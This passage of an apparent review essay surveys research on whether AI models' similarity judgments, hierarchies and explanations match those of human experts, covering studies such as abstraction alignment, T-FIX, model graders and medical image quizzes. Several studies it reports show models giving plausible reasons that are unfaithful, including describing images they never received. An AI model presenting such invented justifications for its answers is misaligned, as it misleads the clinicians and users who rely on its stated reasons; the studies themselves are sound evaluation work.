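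A failure to match is harder to interpret than a success. Several of the caption-trained models scored at chance on the solution that the program judged best, but about 10 percent on another solution that the program had found. The researchers could pick out that second solution only because they knew the right answers. Symmetry can also make the method fail. In the table of six conditions, the infections and the heart conditions have the same internal pattern, so the program could match infections to heart conditions even when given a perfect copy of the physician's matrix.

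### The same similarities from different properties

Two systems can also treat the same items as similar for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people's odd-one-out choices with those of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The two similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. They then broke each matrix down into dimensions, the properties that best account for the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. People judged similarity mostly by what the objects were, whereas the network relied mostly on their appearance.

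People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions. For example, given a strawberry, a cherry and a hammer, both might pick the hammer as the odd one out, people because it isn't a fruit and the network because it isn't red. They would choose differently if a banana replaced the cherry or a fire engine replaced the hammer. Similarly, a dermatologist might group two skin lesions by disease while a network grouped the same two by colour, and nobody would notice the difference until they encountered a lesion of an unusual colour.

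Even a correlation of 1 would not show which properties a system uses. Turning a map by 45 degrees keeps every distance on it the same, but "up" no longer means north. Allowing only non-negative coordinates rules out most such rotations, since they usually make some coordinates negative. Someone still has to look at the objects that score high on a dimension and decide what they have in common.

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between AI models. One model's internal states can often be translated into another's, but this doesn't mean that the two models' concepts match one to one. The researchers extracted concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features. Training for good translation did not reliably produce matching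 concepts, nor did training for matching concepts reliably produce good translation. The researchers also checked their alignment score with people, who saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and had to pick the corresponding set from another. The odds of a correct pick were 2.75 times as high for features with high scores as for features from models that the researchers had not trained to align.

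### Text embeddings and the associations of six experts

Most of these comparisons use everyday objects and ordinary people, but Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, used specialists. Policy analysts often use text embeddings to sort large collections of documents, and the researchers wanted to know whether the embeddings group statements as the analysts would.

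Six experts, five of them from a Danish think tank, worked with short statements about the causes of problems in welfare policy and in the responsible use of AI. In each of 14 rounds, an expert laid out 20 statements on a canvas so that similar ones were close together. Two experts arranged every set separately. The canvas had no labelled axes, so the experts could decide which differences mattered.

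The researchers turned each layout into questions of the form "Is statement A closer to B or to C?" A canvas of 20 statements yields 3,420 such questions. Because guesses would agree half the time, Krippendorff's alpha here is twice the share of agreement, minus 1, so 90 percent agreement gives an alpha of 0.8. Two experts reached that level on questions where B or C was at least about three times as far from A as the other. They agreed much less where the distances were nearly equal. The researchers therefore averaged alpha over a range of cut-offs for how much the distances had to differ.

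None of the 32 embedding models came close to agreeing with the experts as well as the experts agreed with one another. The best model's alpha was lower by 0.18 on the welfare statements and 0.27 on the AI statements. The gaps in percentage agreement are half as large, although the paper describes the alpha gaps as 18 and 27 percentage points. On the AI statements, experts agreed with one another on roughly 82 percent of the questions and with the best model on about 69 percent. A second study in English, with six doctoral students and descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI, found a gap of 0.16 in alpha.

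Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers compared two experts only on questions that both had answered clearly, but compared an expert with a model on every question the expert had answered clearly, so the model's near-ties counted against it. The gap also appeared when they used rank correlation instead, so the scoring is unlikely to explain all of it. As another check, they combined all the experts' layouts into a single map. It scored 0.14 to 0.30 higher than the best models, but it had the advantage of being built from the same layouts it was scored against.

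The models' individual mistakes are more informative than their average scores. One welfare statement was that complicated central regulation leaves municipalities too little freedom. The experts put it closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality and polarisation, because the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The best model put it closer to the statement about inequality and polarisation. The same model placed "Education" correctly but misplaced "Psychiatry", which the experts read as a diagnosis of what was wrong with an institution rather than as the name of a topic.

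A general benchmark only moderately predicted which models would do well. The best model on the experts' statements ranked 14th on the Danish part of the benchmark, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.62. The experts' layouts predicted which models would produce expert-like clusters much better than the benchmark did (0.86 against 0.56), but some of this advantage was built in because the researchers had derived those clusters from the same layouts.

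Twelve people took part in the two studies. Rystrøm and colleagues drew each panel from a narrow group because they wanted to capture how a particular community reads its material. The rankings of the models barely changed when the researchers left out some of the experts, but a panel of municipal officials might well have arranged the statements differently.

### Hierarchies as well as similarities

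A similarity matrix records that oaks resemble willows, but not that both are trees or that trees are plants. Much expert knowledge is organised in levels like these, which image models generally fail to capture, according to *When AI “thinks” like us* from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences.

Researchers can study the layers by having a model build a hierarchy and comparing it with one made by experts. *TaxoBench* (2026) did this with the papers covered by published research surveys. Computer science students who had never seen the surveys' hierarchies built trees averaging 4.6 and 4.7 levels, compared with 4.7 for the experts' trees. Trees built by the language model Kimi-K3 averaged 3.1 levels. The comparison covers only ten surveys. A score for grouping the right papers together also varied a lot depending on whose tree was the reference, while scores that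 took the hierarchy into account varied less.

A model can recover the categories people use without matching how they structure them. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two methods of using language models to classify material from software engineering. The first method recovered more of the categories people had used, but on one dataset it produced over three times as many categories as they had. The second was closer to the human scheme in size and structure but recovered fewer of its categories. Changing the language model made little difference to the results of either method.

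### Passing a model's probabilities up an abstraction graph

Many useful models don't output a hierarchy. An image classifier, for instance, only assigns probabilities to labels. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) introduces a way to test whether such a model's behaviour fits a hierarchy that experts have written.

The method starts from an abstraction graph, which links each concept to more general ones, as oak to tree and tree to plant, without forming loops. It matches each of the model's possible outputs to a concept in the graph and gives that concept the model's probability for the output. Each more general concept then gets the sum of the probabilities of the outputs below it. If a model gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for oak, 0.2 for willow and 0.2 for maple, tree gets 1.0, which means the model is certain that the picture shows a tree but unsure which kind.

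This works best when every concept has a single parent. In the published procedure, a concept with two parents passes its full probability to both, so the values on a level can add up to more than 1.

The first of the paper's three measures, abstraction match, is how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up. It uses entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and grows as the probability spreads out:

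H = −Σ v ln v

match = average over cases of (H at the specific level − H at the general level)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. For the tree picture, entropy at the level of species is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats. One level up it is 0, so the match is 0.95. The researchers show three pictures with roughly this split of probabilities, and the results are very different. (In the table, the first class in each row gets the 0.6.)

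| Classes | One level up | Entropy of classes | Entropy one level up | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, willow, maple | Trees 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Elephant, bear, mushroom | Three separate groups | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The probabilities alone indicate equal uncertainty about all three pictures. But a gardener could still use the first answer, while the third suggests that the model has not recognised the object at all, or that it has grouped things by a property such as being grey.

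The raw match can mislead, because adding up probabilities lowers entropy even for a model that has learned nothing. If a classifier gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01, and the classes form 20 groups of five, its entropy falls from 4.61 to 3.00 nats. That is a match of 1.61, which is higher than for the tree picture. The percentage by which entropy falls, which the researchers' software displays, is a better guide. It is 100 percent for the tree picture and 35 percent for this classifier, so the baseline for comparison here is 35 percent rather than 0.

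The second measure, concept co-confusion, shows which pairs of concepts the model tends to mix up:

co-confusion = Σ H(v₁, v₂) / Σ H(0.5, 0.5)

Both sums run over all the cases, and v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two concepts. A pair with values of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. But the formula as written also gives 0.53 to a pair with values of 0.37 and 0, which the model isn't confusing at all. A high score is therefore a reason to look at the cases.

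The third, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the graph, such as all the concepts more specific than "journalist" and all those more general:

preference = share of cases in which the highest value in part A exceeds the highest value in part B

### An image classifier and its mistakes

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes that its creators sorted into 20 groups. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time. In nearly half of its decisions, its predictions were concentrated on one class or at least on one group. These decisions contained only 18 percent of its mistakes, so most of its errors were not confusions between similar classes, such as oak and maple. Half of the mistakes came from decisions in which its predictions were spread across at least four unrelated concepts.

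The network did well on some groups. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 percent of its uncertainty disappeared when those categories were combined into "people". A system that only has to detect pedestrians could tolerate confusion between them. Error consistency could not show this, since it counts all wrong answers alike. No experts took part in this case, so the researchers themselves judged which mistakes are harmless.

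### How specific a language model's answers are

For the second case, Boggust and colleagues worked with three specialists in testing language models. If a model is asked for Claude Monet's profession, "painter" is a good answer because it is both correct and specific. "Worker" is too general to be useful, and "photographer" is wrong. Existing tests compare one specific answer with one general answer. The researchers instead used WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, which gave them over 1,500 concepts on nine levels for occupations alone.

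In one example, the model had to name the profession of a composer called Push Button. Its top answer was wrong, but it put all its probability on kinds of artist. One of the specialists suggested that a model could use this to improve its answers by giving the most specific concept whose total probability exceeds some threshold. For Push Button, that would be "artist", which is correct.

On questions about where things are, BERT-large favoured the specific answer over the general one 42 percent of the time in the old test, but 97 percent of the time in the wider test, which compared all the more specific words in the graph with all the more general ones. A further test compared every correct answer, at any level, with every other word for the same task. On occupations, BERT-large ranked a correct word highest in only about 1 percent of cases, and the best of the five models did so in 17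 percent. These low scores are partly due to the number of words compared, because one of a handful of correct words had to outrank a very large set of wrong ones. All five models are versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are many generations old.

### Whether confusion reveals concepts

The specialists' findings give reasons to doubt abstraction alignment's assumption that a model confuses things because it treats them as similar. They saw that the model often split its probability between journalist and photographer, which one of them found acceptable because people often do both jobs. But it did the same with lawyer and painter, and the specialists suspected that these two words occur together in the training text. "Professional" received some probability in all 4,994 test sentences, perhaps because people often write that someone "is a professional". These patterns show which words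 the model predicts, and it may still distinguish the concepts in other ways.

Confusion can also come from the evidence. A physician who sees a patient with a fast pulse and low blood pressure may be unsure whether the patient has sepsis or dehydration, even though she considers them different kinds of illness, since one involves an infection and the other a lack of fluid. Her probabilities would still be split one level up in a disease hierarchy, so she would get a poor abstraction match on a case where a good physician should be unsure.

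Boggust and colleagues reply that the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter, because in either case it reflects the boundaries the model has learned and how it will behave. That is reasonable for predicting the model's mistakes, but less convincing as a claim about how the model organises its knowledge. A fairer test would also collect experts' probabilities for the same pictures or charts and check whether the model is uncertain where the experts are not.

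The method cannot detect agreement when a model is certain and correct. If the model assigns oak a probability of 1, entropy is 0 at both levels, so the match is also 0, the same score as for the elephant, bear and mushroom. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest looking for abstractions in the model's internal states. The problem seriously limits the method's use on strong models, which are seldom unsure of the easy cases that make up most tests.

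### When the expert scheme is at fault

When a model's behaviour doesn't fit the graph, the graph may need to change. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. This is correct biology, but the features that separate the groups, such as gills and blowholes, are hardly visible in pictures 32 pixels wide, where all three animals look like large grey shapes in water. The mismatch alone can't show whether the graph should change, because that depends on its purpose. A group for large sea animals would be better for sorting pictures by appearance, but for zoology the graph should stay as it is and the model needs better pictures.

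Other parts of the same scheme are hard to defend for any purpose. Its designers required every group to have exactly five members, so they had to split vehicles into two groups with no clear principle. The network's uncertainty about vehicles in the second group remained at the group level, and there is little reason to want it to disappear there. WordNet has gaps. For example, it places Patagonia in Chile but omits the Chilean town of Coyhaique, so a model that answered with the town would get no credit.

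The third case study involved a medical classification but no model. Boggust and colleagues examined MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records that developers use to train models to assign billing and statistical codes. The codes come from the ninth edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). The ICD-9 graph has 21,116 concepts on seven levels. The researchers counted which codes hospital staff had assigned in 3,372 records and passed the counts up the graph. Two professional medical coders and two managers who oversaw the use of the codes at health organisations then reviewed the results.

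They approved of some patterns, such as the frequent pairing of hormonal and metabolic disease with high blood pressure, since people with diabetes often develop it. The small number of codes for pregnancy and childbirth worried them, because a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic. They were also concerned that staff had often used catch-all codes such as "other and unspecified anemias". Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details and record the most specific diagnosis they can, partly because insurers are then more likely to pay. A model trained on the records could learn to use the vague codes just as freely.

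The catch-all codes could reflect careless coding, a classification that makes them too easy to use, or both. The World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the tenth edition, which supports the view that the ninth edition was part of the problem. The method therefore rediscovered a fault that specialists already knew about, which is good evidence that it can find real faults, but not yet that it can find new ones.

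Only seven specialists took part in the language and medical cases combined, in six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. The study did not compare the method with other ways of examining a model or dataset, so it is unknown whether the coders would have noticed the same problems from a plain table of code frequencies.

A codified scheme is also only one version of what experts know. Boggust and colleagues point out that doctors form their own groupings from training and experience, and that a graph with strict membership can't express degrees of membership. By the biological definition in their example, a schnauzer and a wolf are both dogs, but hardly anyone thinks of the wolf as a typical dog. A model that gave "dog" less weight for the wolf would be closer to most people's concept, even though it would match the graph less well.

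## Right answers given for reasons experts would reject

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One explains its prediction by the patient's temperature of 102°F and fast pulse, the other by the patient being 37 and looking distressed. A physician would take only the first explanation seriously, because 37 is not an age at which sepsis is especially dangerous and many people in hospital look distressed.

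Researchers judge explanations by several standards that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's answer. Expert alignment is how relevant experts consider its claims to the task.

Suppose the model in the sepsis case flagged a patient only because of the 3 a.m. blood test. It could explain the flag in several ways.

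| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Expert-aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure is falling and the patient is confused | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone ordered a blood test at three in the morning | Not very | Yes | No |
| The patient is 37 and looks distressed | To a layperson | No | No |

The explanation about blood pressure is the most worrying, because a physician would accept it without learning about the blood test. Expert alignment can't reveal this problem, since it depends only on what the model writes. It is still useful, because a physician who reads that blood pressure is falling can check the chart and decide whether that supports the diagnosis.

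### How T-FIX scores an explanation

T-FIX extends an earlier benchmark, FIX, which scores explanations made up of groups of input features, such as a patient's temperature and pulse. Each group gets a score for how well it fits the experts' criteria. Each feature then gets the average score of the groups it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all the features in the input.

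Suppose a record contains temperature, pulse, bed number and weight. A group with temperature and pulse scores 1, and a group with pulse and bed number scores 0. Temperature then gets 1, pulse gets 0.5 and bed number gets 0. Weight also gets 0 because it belongs to no group. The explanation scores 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

Written explanations are harder to score because they can be repetitive, include things that aren't in the record and spread one piece of evidence over several sentences. T-FIX therefore starts from a list of criteria for each task, which Havaldar and colleagues settled with five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly and die after an infection. A language model, GPT-5-mini, makes the judgments in the first three of the four scoring steps.

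1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merge any that repeat each other.
2. Discard claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 77 percent of claims pass this step. The others stay in the final average with a score of 0.
3. For each criterion, gather the remaining claims that relate to it and score them as a group. The group gets 1 if it fully captures the criterion, 0.5 if it captures part of it or is vague, and 0 if it misses or contradicts it.
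4. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. Then average over all the claims.

An explanation for a 71-year-old patient might contain these five claims.

| Claim | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient looks distressed | Not in the record | 0 |
| At 71, the patient could deteriorate quickly and is more likely to die of an infection | Fully captures the age criterion | 1 |
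| The patient is breathing fast | Only part of a criterion that requires two signs | 0.5 |
| The lactate level is abnormal | Relevant but vague | 0.5 |
| The patient arrived by ambulance | Matches no criterion | 0 |

The explanation scores (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.4.

The criterion that requires two signs is SIRS, a standard check for inflammation throughout the body. If the explanation also mentioned a temperature of 102°F, the fever and the fast breathing would together meet it. Each claim would then get 1, and the score would rise to 3.5 / 6, or 0.58. An early version of T-FIX scored each claim separately, and the researchers started grouping claims after experts pointed out that some evidence counts only in combination.

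Using the highest score means a claim doesn't lose credit for being loosely related to a second criterion. The researchers prove that taking the maximum is the only rule that meets their four requirements, though those requirements already come close to describing the maximum.

### Good reasons and wrong answers

In the 2026 revision of the paper, six models explained their answers to 100 examples from each of seven tasks, with four prompt styles. The table gives the lowest and highest average for each task.

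| Task | Expert alignment |
|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of its matter | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Rating the politeness of a conversation | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Identifying supernovae and other objects from their changing brightness | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Marking safe and unsafe areas in images of gallbladder surgery | 0.51 to 0.77 |
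| Predicting cardiac arrest from heart traces | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis from health records | 0.30 to 0.56 |

Scores were generally high in cosmology and psychology and lower in medicine, especially for sepsis. Prompts that told the models to reason step by step or to question themselves raised some scores and lowered others. The models tended to draw on a wider range of criteria in the tasks where they scored well. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that using more criteria may produce better explanations, but they note that the evidence is only a correlation.

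Explanations can score highly even when the answers are wrong. On the supernova task, with a plain prompt, the explanations scored between 0.63 and 0.89, but no model identified more than 24 percent of the objects correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified only 4 percent, and its explanations still scored 0.63. Part of the reason is that a claim can be relevant without being enough to identify the object. One explanation cited a decline in brightness at all wavelengths as evidence for a particular type of supernova. The grader gave this claim full marks, but the experts objected that many short-lived events in the sky fade in this way.

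The researchers also checked, within each task, whether explanations scored higher when the answer was right. Most correlations were small or not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that expert alignment and accuracy are largely independent. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the tests could easily have missed a weak link. With 100 examples, each test had an 86 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, but only about a 52 percent chance of detecting one of 0.2. Mistakes by the grader would also hide a weak link. The results still show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether an expert would accept a model's reasons.

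### Weaknesses in the criteria and the scoring

Another language model, o3, drafted the criteria from the academic literature. The experts then removed, added or reworded items, but left about 90 percent unchanged. The drafts may have been good, since much of the relevant knowledge is in textbooks. But an expert might also approve an item on a finished list without thinking it important enough to write down unprompted. The review may have missed some mistakes too, because heart specialists later complained about a definition that treated 30 as an advanced age.

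A list drawn from the literature, like other codified sources, leaves out what experts never wrote down. The sepsis experts said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than fixed scoring systems such as SIRS.

Small differences between models on T-FIX probably mean little, because the rankings can also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-5-mini graded explanations from six models, including its own. Havaldar and colleagues repeated some of the grading with two other models and describe the rankings as largely consistent. But on gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of the six with GPT-5-mini as the grader, second with a Gemini model, and first with a Qwen model. The Gemini grader also ranked GPT-5-mini first on this task, so there is no clear sign that GPT-5-mini favoured itself.

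Six of the researchers, all doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained, checked the grader's work on 35 explanations. They judged its alignment scores to be about 92 percent accurate, but they could see the scores they were checking, which makes agreement more likely. Their agreement with one another on this step, measured by kappa, was only 0.41, partly because they approved nearly all the scores. The domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the grader, though the paper reports no measure of their agreement.

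T-FIX also doesn't penalize leaving out important reasons, because it averages only over the claims the explanation makes. An explanation mentioning only the 71-year-old patient's age could score 1 even if the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. Deleting the two worthless claims from the earlier example would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.67 without adding any information. FIX is less vulnerable to such omissions because it averages over the whole input, so an explanation loses credit for each feature it ignores. A developer who trained a model to score well on T-FIX might get short explanations that make only the safest claims.

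### When a model grades another model's reasoning

A grader can reliably judge whether an answer is correct but still misjudge the reasoning behind it. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared a model grader, Claude Sonnet 5, with native speakers of 11 languages on school maths problems. The grader read other models' solutions, decided whether each answer was correct, and looked for signs that the solving model had noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. For example, a model might note that a rate changes halfway through and then calculate as if it stayed the same.

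The grader and the native speakers agreed closely on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but barely more than chance on the type of failure (kappa 0.09). A second native speaker of each language then judged the same failures to test whether the category was too vague or the grader was applying it differently.

| Who judged the type of failure | Kappa |
|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 0.66 |
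| Grader and first native speakers | 0.07 |
| Grader and second native speakers | 0.09 |
| Grader with the humans' instructions and first native speakers | 0.54 |
| Grader with the humans' instructions and second native speakers | 0.64 |

The top three rows cover 121 solutions and the others cover 106 because Beesetty left out cases that the grader or the second native speakers marked "unclear".

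The people agreed fairly well with each other, so the category was usable. The same model also agreed with them fairly well when given their instructions, so most of the trouble came from the original prompt. That prompt defined the category more widely, to include cases where a model had invented parts of the problem. It also told the grader to look for several types of failure at once and to judge against the answer key, and it gave no example. Beesetty couldn't determine which of these differences mattered most. The people and the reprompted grader had all seen the same example, so they may have agreed partly because it led them to read the category in the same narrow way.

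Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one problem, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the fact that a man's 702 puppies had spots. As translated, the correct share of spotted puppies was 11 percent, but the answer key gave 89. Across 32 solutions to this problem and a similar one, the grader recorded a reasoning failure in 27, while native speakers recorded it in 4 and 8 in their two rounds of review. An expert who read only the grader's totals would have concluded that the models kept losing track of information that was missing from the translations.

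The totals also depended on a minor choice, the order in which the procedure checked for each type of failure. About half of the failures showed signs of more than one type, and the procedure assigned each failure to the first type that fitted. Reversing the order of two checks changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models.

The study covers only eight kinds of maths problem and one category that Beesetty defined, so the exact figures may not apply to explanations of sepsis. But it shows how to test a grader such as the one in T-FIX. At least two experts would need to score each claim the grader scored, without seeing its scores. Even good agreement would not show that the grader is valid, because, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) argues, the human judgments may themselves be invalid. Researchers often collect them inconsistently, and it can be unclear whether people are judging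 the quality the researchers mean to measure.

### Correct diagnoses from misread images

Experts can also check a model's reasons directly, which takes longer but doesn't depend on a model grader. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, did this with 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with an image and five possible answers. They gave the questions to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, and to nine physicians, who each answered only questions in their own specialty.

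| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Senior medical student | 61.4% |
| Physicians, from memory | 77.8% |
| GPT-4V | 81.6% |
| Physicians, with reference sources | 95.2% |

GPT-4V answered about as accurately as physicians working from memory, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. GPT-4V also correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians got wrong from memory.

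The prompt asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. The physicians checked each part against the journal's official explanation. Of GPT-4V's correct answers, 35.5 percent had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2 percent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a rare form of syphilis but failed to recognise that two lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease.

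If a model misdescribes an image but still picks the right diagnosis, the answer may have come from the wording of the question, from the list of options or from something in the image that the description left out. The study shows that the model's stated reasons were bad, but it doesn't reveal which of these sources led to the answer.

Jin and colleagues did not check the physicians' own reasons, so it is also unclear how unusual a rate of 35.5 percent is. Physicians sometimes guess correctly too, and the study has no measure of how often their reasoning is sound. In the main results, a single physician judged each explanation. When additional physicians judged 34 of the cases, agreement between physicians (kappa) was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning, so the finding about images depends on the less reliable judgments. The true rate could be higher than 35.5 percent,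 because physicians who knew less may have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92).

The researchers collected GPT-4V's answers in October 2023 and March 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Later work has tested more directly whether newer models use the images.

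### Taking away the evidence

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on an image is to remove or change the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on medical questions with pictures in *The Illusion of Readiness*. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (*New England Journal of Medicine* questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
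| Remove the image (questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image (175 questions that clinicians agreed require it) | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| With the image already removed, replace all the wrong options with irrelevant ones (same 175 questions) | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Replace the image with one that fits a wrong option, which becomes the right answer (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

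The small drop on the *JAMA* questions may be due more to the questions than to the model. Many of them describe the patient in words, so a physician could probably answer some of them without the image too. The 175 questions that require an image are a better test. GPT-5 scored nearly twice the 20 percent expected by chance on these questions without seeing the images.

Some of that could be reasonable guessing, for example from how common the diseases are. But GPT-5's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options. This suggests it had relied on the original set of options, which it may have seen in training, since many of these questions are online. A physician would not regard the other options as evidence about what disease a patient has.

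The test with substituted images comes closest to testing a model's reasons. If the image determines the answer, replacing the image should change the answer, but GPT-5 often failed to choose the new correct option. It was still right about half the time, well above chance, so the images did influence its answers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy.

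Other results are weaker. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7 to 32.0 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that it relied on the options' positions. The drop is only ten answers out of 175. When GPT-5 could see the images, shuffling raised its accuracy by about the same amount, which the researchers suggest may be chance.

The scoring can also penalise the most sensible response. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 percent on the 175 questions without images because it mostly refused to answer, as a physician would if asked for a diagnosis from a missing X-ray. Counting only correct answers makes GPT-4o look far worse than the models that guessed.

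In examples from the study, models that had no image still explained their answers by describing what it supposedly showed. Such a description can be plausible and mention exactly the features a specialist would look for, but it can't be faithful, because those features weren't in the model's input. T-FIX would give these claims no credit if its second step worked properly, since the input doesn't support them. It would not detect the harder case in which the image is present and the description is accurate, but the model still got its answer from the options. Detecting that requires changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes.

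Newer models have replaced most of those in this study too. In the more recent T-FIX results, from models available in January 2026, the explanations again fitted experts' criteria least well in medicine. Surgeons who reviewed some of these explanations also found descriptions of tissue that wasn't in the picture.

### Rating news outlets without reading them

A similar question arises outside medicine when models judge whether news outlets are reliable. NewsGuard employs people to rate outlets on criteria such as accuracy, transparency and whether they correct their mistakes. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages and asked them to rate each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable". The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less consistent on the reliable outlets,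 and GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable.

The prompt did not define reliability, and a homepage rarely shows how an outlet handles corrections, so the models must have reached many of the same ratings in some other way. Loru and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence about how they did so.

The most informative test gave the models only the outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their agreement with NewsGuard without reading the page, presumably because they had learned the outlets' reputations in training. Relying on reputation can be reasonable, since a media expert would also recognise a well-known newspaper from its address, and the newspaper's reputation may rest on the same qualities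 that NewsGuard checks. But a model that relies on reputation can't detect when an outlet's standards change, and it has little information about new outlets.

The researchers also asked the models which words had determined their ratings. For unreliable outlets, these included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state", while "local news" often appeared for reliable ones. Words summarising the pages' content were similar for both groups. The researchers infer that the models respond to framing and tone more than to topics. However, these lists are the models' own explanations, so they may be unfaithful. A model could rate an outlet by recognising its web address, then pick out words on the page that fit the rating.

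The pattern of errors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the models' own explanations. All three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Counting political language against an outlet would produce this pattern, but so would training text that contained more criticism of right-leaning outlets.

In a smaller test on 71 outlets, two of the models could read further pages and search the web, and they had to choose their own criteria. They chose sensible ones, most often transparency and bias, but often didn't do the work needed to apply them. Gemini looked at specific articles for only 21 percent of the outlets and GPT for 33 percent, and each searched the web for less than a quarter.

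A later version of the study, published in *PNAS*, covers six models and includes human evaluators. Its summary, quoted in Bownds's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025), suggests that models "may rely on lexical associations". *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, an announcement from the researchers' own university, Sapienza, drops the "may" and describes the models as using such associations and not critical reasoning. The earlier evidence supports only the cautious version. It shows that the models can match the experts without following the experts' procedure, but not whether they use wording, reputation or both.

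Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four newer models on a related task, judging whether single articles were real or fake. The study tests whether an irrelevant feature makes models more likely to judge an article fake, though it doesn't repeat the comparison with NewsGuard. All 1,800 articles in the main comparison were real, and 1,421 were celebrity news.

| Model | Real celebrity news called fake | Real hard news called fake |
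|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no clear difference between the two kinds of news, so not all models have this bias.

To test whether the writing style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the celebrity articles in the style of hard news. DeepSeek called 10 percent of them fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22 to 32 percent. Sensational style therefore does not seem to be the main cause. But the rewritten articles kept the same people and events, so the models could still have been reacting to the celebrities' names or to the subject.

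DeepSeek's judgments were also unstable. When Lai repeated the test with the same prompt on the 249 celebrity articles DeepSeek had wrongly rejected, it changed its verdict on 94 of them. Telling it to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected half of the remaining 155. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same approach corrected 3 mistakes and introduced 7 new ones.

Lai also examined the reasons the two models gave for 85 of their wrong verdicts. In 35 cases, the stated reason was that nobody could verify claims about a person's private life, and in 27 it was distrust of entertainment journalism (6 cases involved both). An editor would reject the distrust but might accept the point about verification, since the models had only the article's text and no way to check it. Even so, being unable to verify an article is a reason to be unsure about it, not to call it fake. The prompt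 allowed only "real" or "fake" as a verdict, so the models could express uncertainty only through the accompanying credibility score.

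## Correct definitions without correct use

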